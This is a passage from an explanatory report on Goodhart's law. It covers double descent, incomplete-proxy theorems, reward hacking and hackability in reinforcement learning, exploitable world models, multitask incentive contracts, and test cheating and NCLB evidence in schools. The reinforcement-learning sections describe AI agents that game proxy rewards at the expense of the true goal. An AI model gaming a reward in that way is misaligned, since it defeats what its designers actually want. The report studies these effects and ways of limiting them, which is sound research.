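Neural networks may fare better than this example suggests. Hastie and colleagues analyse a case in which the features are all noisy readings of a few underlying factors, so each new feature provides more information about the same factors. The error can then keep falling as the number of features grows beyond the sample size, which resembles what researchers see in neural networks. The comparison is loose, since a network learns its features during training, while the features in these proofs are fixed in advance.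 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also cautions that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalise better.

### Longer training and greater capacity

People use "more optimisation" for both longer training and a larger model, and the regression shows how differently the two can behave.

Suppose the analyst fits her 90-feature model by gradient descent, starting with every weight at zero and adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the training error. Her excess error starts at 5σ², the excess error from always predicting zero. It falls as the model learns the signal, then climbs to 10σ² as the weights approach the least-squares solution. Training therefore leaves her with a worse model than the one she started with, and she would have done better to stop early.

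With 200 features, training to the end leaves an excess error of 3.5σ², and with 10,000 it leaves slightly less than 5σ². Training these larger models can't do net harm, however long she continues, because Hastie and colleagues show that gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest-weight solution used in the table. In more complicated models, the effect of longer training can change direction. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) cites experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues in which double descent appeared over the course of training as well as with model size.

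A more capable optimiser does not always do more damage. Increasing the number of features from 50 to 98 causes severe damage, but increasing it further to 1,000 removes nearly all of it. The damage is greatest at intermediate capacity, where the model is just strong enough to achieve a perfect score and has no freedom in how it does so.

Whether a model's size is "middling" depends on the amount of data, so adding samples can make the result worse even though it makes the training loss a more accurate proxy. With 200 features and the same signal, going from 100 samples to 190 raises the excess error from 3.5σ² to about 21σ², because the sample size is then close to the number of features. With 400 samples, the error drops to 1.0σ². Improving a proxy without changing the optimiser therefore may not improve the outcome at every step. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points out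 that researchers had plotted such curves against sample size before anyone used the term "double descent".

### Evidence from large models

The regression curve is hard to find in today's language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how these models improve with size. It suggests that ordinary practices such as early stopping may prevent it, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a neural network's complexity. The recent evidence of harm comes from more specific situations and gives mixed support to the idea that making models larger fixes the problem.

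In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer training can make a language model perform worse. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text (pre-training), then train it briefly on selected examples so that it follows instructions (fine-tuning). The researchers fine-tuned several saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, in the same way. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion.

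This reversal is far from net harm, because a model pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens is still much better than an untrained one. It also differs from ordinary overfitting, because before fine-tuning the model kept improving on every test as pre-training went on. The proxy that failed was the model's performance before fine-tuning, which developers use as a guide to how good the finished model will be.

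Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models, the noise did more damage the longer the models had been pre-trained. Eventually this damage outweighed the gains from further pre-training. These experiments also avoided a weakness of the OLMo comparison, in which the saved versions came from different points on a single run's learning-rate schedule.

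A 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline. This doesn't show whether larger size prevents the decline or only postpones it, because the larger model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, against 2,500 for the smaller one when its decline began. The larger model would have needed more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, always devoting 10% of the training text to repeats. The repeats ranged from a large pool of documents used a few times to a tiny pool used thousands of times, and the error on new text usually peaked somewhere in between. The worst case for the smallest model was about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens, and for the largest it was about 155 repeats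 of 4.5 million tokens. This fits the idea that repetition does the most damage when the material to memorise is about as much as the model can hold. The researchers also found the same kind of peak in a linear regression with duplicated samples.

But repeated data didn't harm the larger models less. At its worst point, the 34-million-parameter model did as well as a model trained without repeats on 81% of the computing power, and the 344-million-parameter model only as well as one trained on 67%. The larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the peak as firm but these percentages as estimates, because the percentages come from a curve fitted to six training runs. Error rose by only about 1% to 4%.

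Image generators are the clearest case in which extra capacity fails to help. Most are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from noisy versions of their training images, then create new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with between about 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces, for a very long time and without measures to prevent overfitting. As network size increased, the error on new images fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but settled above its earlier minimum. The largest networks moved towards reproducing their training photographs.

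In the regression with more features than samples, many solutions have zero training error, and a larger model can use a mild one. A diffusion model has much less freedom, because it normally sees each training image with around 2,000 different patterns of noise. The solution with the lowest possible training loss steers noisy images back to the training images. Nobody wants that solution, but extra capacity on its own brings a network closer to it. Urfin and colleagues find that large networks still give the best results, but only with a restraint such as early stopping.

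### Where the comparison with institutions holds

Some institutional failures are literally overfitting. If a ministry fits a school funding formula with 90 adjustable terms to last year's figures from 100 schools, the formula will probably match those figures closely but allocate next year's money badly. A rulebook with a clause for nearly every past case will probably handle new cases badly for the same reason.

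More capacity can also cure the problem outside machine learning when pursuing the proxy harms the goal only by using up scarce resources. On the drill curve from the start of this report, learning fell because test practice took time from other lessons. A school with more teachers and longer hours could provide the practice and keep the lessons. Sohl-Dickstein lists greater capacity among his possible remedies for this reason, and gives research into clean energy as an example. With enough cheap clean power, a country would no longer have to choose between economic output and clean air.

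A school given more teachers must still spend the extra hours on lessons. In regression, the fitting procedure selects the smallest weights that fit the data by default, which keeps the large model from overfitting. An institution can meet its target in many ways, and no comparable default guides its choice. If the head teacher's salary depends on test scores, the new teachers may well run more test practice. Sohl-Dickstein warns against trying to repair institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

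In other cases the best possible proxy score comes with a bad outcome, as it did for the diffusion models. For example, a regulator might judge a gambling company's service to its customers by how much they choose to bet. Small bets may be a fair sign that people are enjoying themselves, but the highest totals come from people who can't stop. A company with better data and more staff will be better at finding those people, and the conflict between high betting totals and good service will remain however large the company grows.

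A similar problem arises in machine learning when the labels are wrong. Suppose a university trains a model to identify promising applicants, using exam results as the measure of promise. A larger model may predict new applicants' exam results more accurately, which solves the overfitting problem. But if exam results are a poor measure of promise, these predictions won't reliably identify promising applicants.

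The theory of overfitting also assumes that new data resemble the training data, which often stops being true once a system is in use. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, but they stress that a deployed algorithm can change the people it serves, and therefore the data it later receives. In their simulated recommender system, the proxy underestimates how far past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Yet the version with the highest proxy score achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best available version achieved 56,539. Trying a million versions would not have helped, because a longer search would only have found the proxy's maximum more exactly and would not have corrected the proxy's underestimate.

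## Proxies that leave out part of the goal

Any proxy that counts only some of the things people value can do harm in the same way as the test drill, if the counted and uncounted things draw on the same resources. This can happen even if the proxy measures what it counts perfectly.

Suppose a school can run up to ten hours of after-school classes a week, and currently runs one hour of maths and one of music, leaving eight hours unused. The goal is the value of the classes to the pupils, which is ln x + ln y for x hours of maths and y hours of music, so doubling the time for either subject always adds the same amount. The ministry tests only maths, so the proxy is ln x.

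| Maths (x) | Music (y) | Proxy (ln x) | Goal (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Until maths reaches nine hours, the school adds it by filling idle time, so the goal rises exactly as fast as the proxy. After that, each extra minute of maths replaces a minute of music. Going from 9 to 9.9 hours of maths raises the proxy by about 0.1 but erases the whole gain in the goal. Adding about five more minutes raises the proxy by about 0.01 and lowers the goal by another 2.29. The best timetable, five hours of each subject, would have given a goal value of 3.22, but the school never reaches it at any stage.

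This is a case of extremal Goodhart, because the proxy matched the goal perfectly as long as the school still had idle hours to fill. It differs from selection on a noisy score, where an error unrelated to quality could not do net harm. Here the discrepancy is −ln y, and it grows as the proxy nears its maximum, because under the budget x can only get close to 10 if y shrinks.

### When the loss has no limit

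*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this idea into a general model. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. A constraint function C limits which combinations are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. She gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot increases the proxy until it is as close as possible to its highest achievable value.

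They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This holds however many attributes the proxy includes, so optimising a proxy that covers 99 out of 100 still drives the remaining one to its minimum. Whether that is a disaster depends on how bad the minimum is.

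Their main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, there is some floor low enough that the robot ends up at or below u. If it fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which the robot can keep returning to states above a fixed level of utility, however low the floors are. The after-school classes satisfy the condition if the attributes are ln x and ln y, which can fall without limit as the hours shrink.

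The introduction to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* says that any fixed incomplete proxy is guaranteed to leave the person arbitrarily worse off eventually, but the theorem holds only if the floor is low enough. If the law required half an hour of music a week, the school would stop at 9.5 hours of maths. The value there is 1.56, which is a reversal but still well above the start. Net harm in this example requires music to fall below about six minutes a week. Maier and colleagues also write that leaving out relevant features makes optimisation trade arbitrarily large losses in them for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. The last row of the table shows such a trade, which depends on the same conditions.

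Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and the designers tell it to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. Total utility can first rise to 20, when all four values are 5, but it ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

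In this example, taking resources from an uncounted good can help at first, if the world started with plenty of it. The loss is also limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of their main theorem, but that seems to be a mistake. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up room rather than free it. The system therefore gains nothing by going further, and the total settles at 14.1 whichever two attributes the designers choose.

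### What each condition does

Suppose the school's maths and music teachers have separate budgets, of nine hours and one hour. The school then uses all nine hours of maths, with a value of 2.20. The proxy gives no reason to keep the music lesson, so a careless head teacher might let it lapse, but cutting it would not improve the maths results. If music made pupils better at maths, a school chasing maths results would keep some music. The damage comes from shared resources. Economists study the same problem in employment contracts under the name of multitask incentives.

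The other main condition is that returns diminish. Suppose instead that each hour of a subject is worth the same, however many hours there are. If maths and music are both worth one point an hour, then once the timetable is full, swapping music for maths leaves the total at 10. If maths is worth two points an hour and music one, every swap is an improvement. If music is worth two and maths one, every swap does harm, but testing music instead of maths would have avoided it. So with constant returns, the result depends on which good the proxy counts. When returns diminish, the harm comes eventually whichever good it counts, because each extra unit of that good is worth less and each lost unit of the other is worth more.

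Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this using what they call sensitivity, the utility gained from slightly more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses. In the school, the sensitivity of maths is 1/x and that of music is 1/y, so with nine hours of maths and one of music, an extra minute of music adds nine times as much utility as an extra minute of maths. They prove that their main condition holds under three assumptions: each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero; the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use; and the resources needed for each extra unit of an attribute never get close to zero.

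A larger budget delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. If the school could run a hundred hours of classes, filling the idle time would raise the goal to 4.60, and net harm would begin only when music fell below 36 seconds a week. But the highest possible maths score would still require no music. Unlike in the regression examples, where a larger model could reach a perfect score in a mild way, there is only one way to reach the maximum here, and an optimiser that gets closer to it does more damage.

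It is unclear how often real cases meet these conditions. The NeurIPS conference accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) with a favourable meta-review, but this summary of the referees' opinions recorded a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Shared resources and diminishing returns are fairly common. The less realistic assumptions are that someone pursues one fixed proxy to its limit and that nothing else, such as a law or complaints from parents, limits how far the omitted parts of the goal can fall.

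### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a robot that has to leave the uncounted attributes unchanged. The proxy then rises only when utility does, so over-optimisation cannot occur. In the school example, this rule stops maths at nine hours and secures the 2.20. The rule is difficult to follow because the robot has to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

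Their other approach is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. This achieves nothing without further assumptions, because in the worst case the robot destroys a large amount of some uncounted good for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the safest plan is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up uncounted goods only as much as it must to increase the counted ones. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment, small improvements in the proxy are guaranteed to also improve utility. The person updates the proxy when the sensitivities change.

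Suppose the school's timetable had reached nine hours of maths and one of music. If the ministry then switched its test from maths to music, the school would move towards five hours of each, and the value would rise from 2.20 to 3.22. If the ministry reacted too slowly, the school would go past five hours of music and begin to spend too little time on maths. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the robot to change the world slowly enough for the person to respond. They also show that combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state.

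All of this assumes the person knows which attribute matters most at each moment and can put it into the proxy. That assumption is reasonable if she left music out to keep the test short, but not if she left it out because nobody knows how to measure it, since she then can't switch to it later.

### The same effect in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns which actions earn the most reward in each situation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why pursuing a proxy reward can first raise and then lower the true reward.

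They represent each policy as a point in space whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. A policy's score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward is a direction through this solid, and policies further in that direction score higher. The distance between a proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions, which is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

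A two-dimensional example can show the effect. Suppose an agent does x jobs of one kind and y jobs of another. The true reward gives one point for every job, while the proxy counts only the first kind, so the directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 45° apart. Jobs of the first kind take twice as long as jobs of the second, so the time limit is 2x + y ≤ 10. The agent starts at x = 1 and y = 7, with a true reward of 8.

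The agent raises the proxy fastest by increasing x and leaving y alone, which brings it to the edge at x = 1.5 with a true reward of 8.5. To raise the proxy further, it has to move along the edge, giving up two jobs of the second kind for each extra one of the first. It ends at x = 5 and y = 0 with a true reward of 5, which is net harm. If the second job were the slow one instead, so that the limit was x + 2y ≤ 16, the agent would reach the edge with a true reward of 9, and moving along it would raise the true reward to 16.

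The two cases differ in how the edge is tilted. A line pointing outwards at right angles to the edge is 27° from the proxy's direction in the first case and 63° in the second. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can start to fall at a boundary only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and this line. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is 45° in both cases, so this condition is met only in the first.

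A real problem has many more dimensions, and the path meets one face after another. At each face the path turns, and the proxy then rises less per unit of distance. The angle between the path and the proxy is now wider, so the path is more likely to lead away from the true reward as well. The risk that the true reward falls therefore grows with optimisation pressure, and it is smaller for proxies close to the true reward. Unlike in the school example, the true reward can turn downwards without diminishing returns, because the faces change the rate of exchange. The loss is finite, however, because the solid has a finite size.

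### When to stop, and what it costs

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The agent should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's direction vector).

If the path's next step is at an angle α to the proxy, some possible true reward within θ of the proxy is at an angle α + θ to the step. If α + θ exceeds 90°, the step would lower that reward. The inequality expresses the same condition using quantities the designer can calculate. In the sketch, the threshold is sin 45°, or about 0.71. The first stretch gains 1.0 of proxy reward per unit of distance, so the agent continues. Sliding along the edge gains 0.45 in the first case, where the agent correctly stops, and 0.89 in the second, where it correctly continues.

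The rule guards against every reward within the angle, not just the true one. If the true reward had been positive for the first job and negative for the second, it would also have been 45° from the proxy. Sliding along the edge in the first case would then have raised the true reward from −5.5 to 5, but the agent would still have stopped. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stopping point is the best one on the path for the least favourable reward, which is a weaker claim than that it is best for the true reward.

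They tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at different distances from it. As they increased optimisation pressure, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)".

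That figure counts every reversal, whether or not the agent ended up worse than the random policy it started from. It also depends on how the researchers drew their rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The falls in true reward were mostly small. In follow-up experiments on random environments, the fitted averages were around 1% to 3% of the range between the worst and best possible true reward, presumably counting the cases with no fall. Wider angles went with larger falls, as the theory predicts, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no significant difference to the size of the falls.

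Stopping early prevented a fall in every case, at a considerable price.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids, random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover two ways of applying optimisation pressure, which gave almost the same results. Some individual runs lost all their reward by stopping early, and one gained 62%.

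Even when a reversal did occur, stopping was often worse than continuing. Using only the runs with a fall, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of the fall to the reward lost by stopping. The line crosses zero at a fall of about a fifth of the full range, so for smaller falls, an agent that kept optimising did better on average than one that stopped. The fit is loose, but it supports their advice to use the method when avoiding a reversal is essential.

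The guarantee also depends on θ, the angle between the proxy and true rewards. In the experiments, the researchers had built both rewards, so they could calculate θ. A designer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate it, for example from expert judgements of a sample of behaviour. If her estimate of θ is too low, the outcome may be as bad as with no rule. If it is too high, the agent stops sooner than it needs to. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that, instead of halting the agent when the rule says to stop, the designer collect more information about the true reward and use it to reduce θ. Other stopping rules don't require θ, but they require another source of information about the goal.

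### Why almost every proxy could do harm

A proxy that never ranks a worse policy above a better one might avoid this problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy is possible. It defines two reward functions as hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the first reward but lower on the second. If no such pair of policies exists, improving a policy on one reward can never make it worse on the other.

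They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, because the proxy never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that is worth more to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. An omission is safe here as long as everything left out is together worth no more than any single thing the proxy counts.

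The safe case is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom scores them 0.5 and 0, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every slight variation on it, then any two rewards are hackable unless one gives the same score to every policy in the set or both rank all of them in the same order. To see why in the polytope, let a and b be arrows of length 1 in the directions of the two rewards, at an angle θ to each other. A small step in the direction a − b changes the first reward in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1. If the directions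 differ at all, the first change is positive and the second is negative, so the two rewards disagree about whether the policy before or after the step is better.

Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best still contains an open set. The same is true of policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, every reward has some useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 paper that extends this work, makes a small correction to the finite case by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line.

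### Possible harm and likely harm

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized." Their theorem supports the first claim, but the second needs further argument. Hackability requires only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order, however small the difference. It doesn't imply that an optimiser will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the difference will matter.

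They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically. If a robot learning to wash dishes found a policy that solved climate change instead, that policy would have a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. The existence of such a policy makes the pair of rewards hackable, but no dishwashing robot is going to find it and then give it up for one that cleans dishes better. They suggest weighting each disagreement between the rewards by how likely an optimiser is to encounter it, or ignoring disagreements below a certain size.

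In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, nearly all the proxies pointed in a different direction from the true reward and were therefore hackable, but the true reward fell from its peak in fewer than one case in five.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition much closer to net harm. It starts from a reference policy, such as the behaviour of a system already in use, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

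If the after-school classes must by law include at least half an hour of music, the proxy is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because it scores 9.5 hours of maths above 9 although the pupils are better off with 9. By the later definition, it is not hackable relative to the original timetable, because even the timetable with the highest proxy score is worth 1.56 and the original was worth 0. Without the legal minimum, maximising the proxy eliminates music, and the result is far worse than the original. However, the later definition considers only the outcome at the proxy's maximum, and an optimiser that stops short of that maximum may never reach the harm.

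### Faulty models of the world

A correct reward doesn't remove the problem if the agent is wrong about what its actions will do. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the result of each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls such a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly, or all the policies are equally good in the model or in reality. The proof differs from the one for rewards because a policy's score is not a linear function of the model's predictions. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies also doesn't provide the guarantee it does for rewards, since the paper gives a finite case in which no useful unexploitable model exists.

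The paper then replaces the yes-or-no question with one about size. It asks when the model and reality can disagree about two policies by more than ε each, so that the model prefers one by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any single step, and let h be the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the paper's bound can be rearranged to show that no disagreement is larger than

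ε = δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1)).

With an error of one part in a thousand and a horizon of 10 steps, the worst possible disagreement is 0.09 out of a possible total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is 9 out of a possible 100. Looking ten times as far ahead therefore multiplies the worst possible disagreement by about a hundred, and its share of the possible reward by about ten. These figures are upper limits, and a given model may do much better. But a designer who can estimate the error in her model can use these limits to choose a horizon over which the agent's mistakes would be too small to matter.

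## When people and institutions respond to the measure

A measure can fail even when it is accurate, because the people it measures can change what they do. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), typists apparently tapped the same key repeatedly during their lunch hours. The counter recorded every keystroke correctly, and before the scheme began its count was presumably a fair guide to how much typing someone had done.

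The typists changed their behaviour because of the count, whereas the reading programmes a ministry chooses among are the same whether or not it looks at their noisy scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law both cover cases like the typists', in which acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard economic model of the problem. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward output. One of their examples is a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and essay-writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

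In a version with two tasks, a teacher spends t₁ hours on tested skills and t₂ hours on untested ones. Her pupils gain B(t₁, t₂) and her effort costs her C(t₁, t₂), both measured in the same units as her pay. The school sees only a test result, t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays her a salary β plus a bonus of α for each unit of the result.

She dislikes risk, to a degree r, so an uncertain bonus is worth less to her than a certain one with the same average. The model puts this loss at ½rα²σ². Adding up what the school and the teacher each get from the arrangement gives

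B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

The salary β drops out, because it only moves money from one to the other. The best contract is the one that makes this total as large as possible, given how the teacher will respond to it. She adds tested teaching until another hour would cost her as much effort as it earns in bonus. She adds untested teaching until another hour would be a burden, since it earns her nothing. Solving for the best bonus gives

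α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to pupils of an extra hour of tested and untested teaching, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra hours of each kind become tiring, and C₁₂ is how much an extra hour of one kind adds to the burden of an extra hour of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested teaching the teacher gives up for each hour of tested teaching she adds. The numerator is therefore the net benefit to pupils of one more tested hour.

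Suppose a teacher gives up half an hour of untested teaching for each hour of tested teaching she adds (C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = ½), and that a tested hour is worth 3 to her pupils. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus depends on the value of the untested teaching.

| Value of an untested hour | Net value of one more tested hour | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
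| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 |

In the row where both kinds of teaching are worth 3, a bonus of 1.5 leads the teacher to add two tested hours and drop one untested hour. Her pupils gain 3, and the extra effort costs her 1.5. If the school ignores untested skills and offers the full 3, she changes her hours by twice as much. Her pupils then gain 6, but the effort also costs her 6, which the school has to make up in salary, so the bonus no longer has any net benefit.

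In the last row, any bonus leaves the pupils worse off than a plain salary would, even though the measure has no error in it. A noisy test would be a further reason for a weak bonus, because it exposes the teacher to risk. If rσ² were 4, for example, the 1.5 would shrink to about 0.38. But noise can only shrink the best bonus towards zero, not make it negative.

In the model, stronger incentives are sometimes better. If teaching basic skills makes the other lessons easier to give, C₁₂ is negative. With C₁₂ = −½, the best bonus in the same row rises from 1.5 to 4.5. The model assumes that the teacher does some untested teaching without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, since people often enjoy their work up to a point.

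### When no bonus is the best bonus

Their most striking result concerns a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, courteous or helpful. The job is worthless to her without some of that care. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and he minds only the total, not how he divides them.

If the client pays the builder a fixed fee, he has no reason to refuse when she asks him to split his time sensibly between punctuality and care. If she adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, every hour he spends on care costs him money, so he takes no care and the value of the job falls to zero. If she penalises punctuality, he ignores the deadline and works less. The fixed fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

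The drop is sudden because the builder doesn't care which task he does. Someone who took pride in careful work, or found a whole day of rushing tiring, would respond to a small bonus with a small change, as the teacher does. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that home renovation may also lack deadline bonuses because owners change their plans so often that the deadlines would lapse.

The way firms pay people offers some support for the general idea. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Unlike a salaried manager, the franchisee also owned the restaurant's long-term value, so he would lose by running it down to raise this year's sales.

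This shows that firms behave as the model predicts, but seeing what happens when they don't would be stronger evidence. Public services provide some of that evidence, because governments have attached rewards and penalties to partial measures like these.

### Cheating and learning in schools

Sohl-Dickstein's school example combines two claims, that testing leads teachers to teach to the test and that pupils end up worse educated. There is good evidence for the first claim.

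In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for the crudest response, teachers or administrators altering their pupils' answers. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades gave on a standard reading and maths test between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classes with two unusual features. One was a large jump in scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, since a rise produced by altered answers leaves pupils with no extra knowledge for the next test. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same answers to a run of hard questions.

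In ordinary classes, suspicious answers were largely unrelated to a jump and subsequent fall in test scores. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with a jump and a fall rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that it occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year, with estimates ranging from 3.4% to 5.6% depending on the cutoff they used.

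They then tested the method by tampering with real answer sheets. When they corrected six answers for half the students in a class, the method detected the tampering less than 60% of the time. When they imitated a good teacher who produced the same improvement, it wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time. The Chicago schools also let them retest some classes under supervision. Scores dropped sharply in the classes they suspected and held up in the others.

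The amount of cheating depended on incentives. In 1996 new leadership made the test matter much more, especially for low-achieving pupils, and cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones. Cheating was also less common where it was harder, as in mixed-grade classes taking two different tests at once.

All this shows a widening gap between scores and learning, but not that anyone learned less. A teacher who corrects answer sheets after the test doesn't change what her pupils know. The pupils could still suffer later, for instance if a false score hid a child's need for help.

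Test pressure can also make pupils learn more. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that accountability policies raised achievement, and others finding that schools neglected untested subjects and placed more children in special education. The No Child Left Behind Act required every American state to test pupils annually and to impose consequences on schools that fell short. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011), the best-known study of the Act, compared changes in scores in states that already had such systems with changes in states where the consequences were new.

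They used a separate national test that carried no rewards or penalties for schools, so teachers had little reason to drill for it. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-graders also made some gains in maths, mostly among weaker pupils, but there was no sign of improvement in fourth-grade reading. The maths result is hard to dismiss as gaming, and it contradicts the idea that schools were already past the point where more pressure makes pupils worse at the tested subject.

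The gains in maths may have come at the expense of other subjects. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) found that schools shifted teaching time towards maths and reading, as the multitask model predicts. Nobody has measured any loss in history and music in a way that allows comparison with the gain in maths. The evidence from schools therefore shows real gains on one part of the goal and a probable loss on others, but it does not establish whether the overall effect was good or bad.

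### Waiting times in English hospitals

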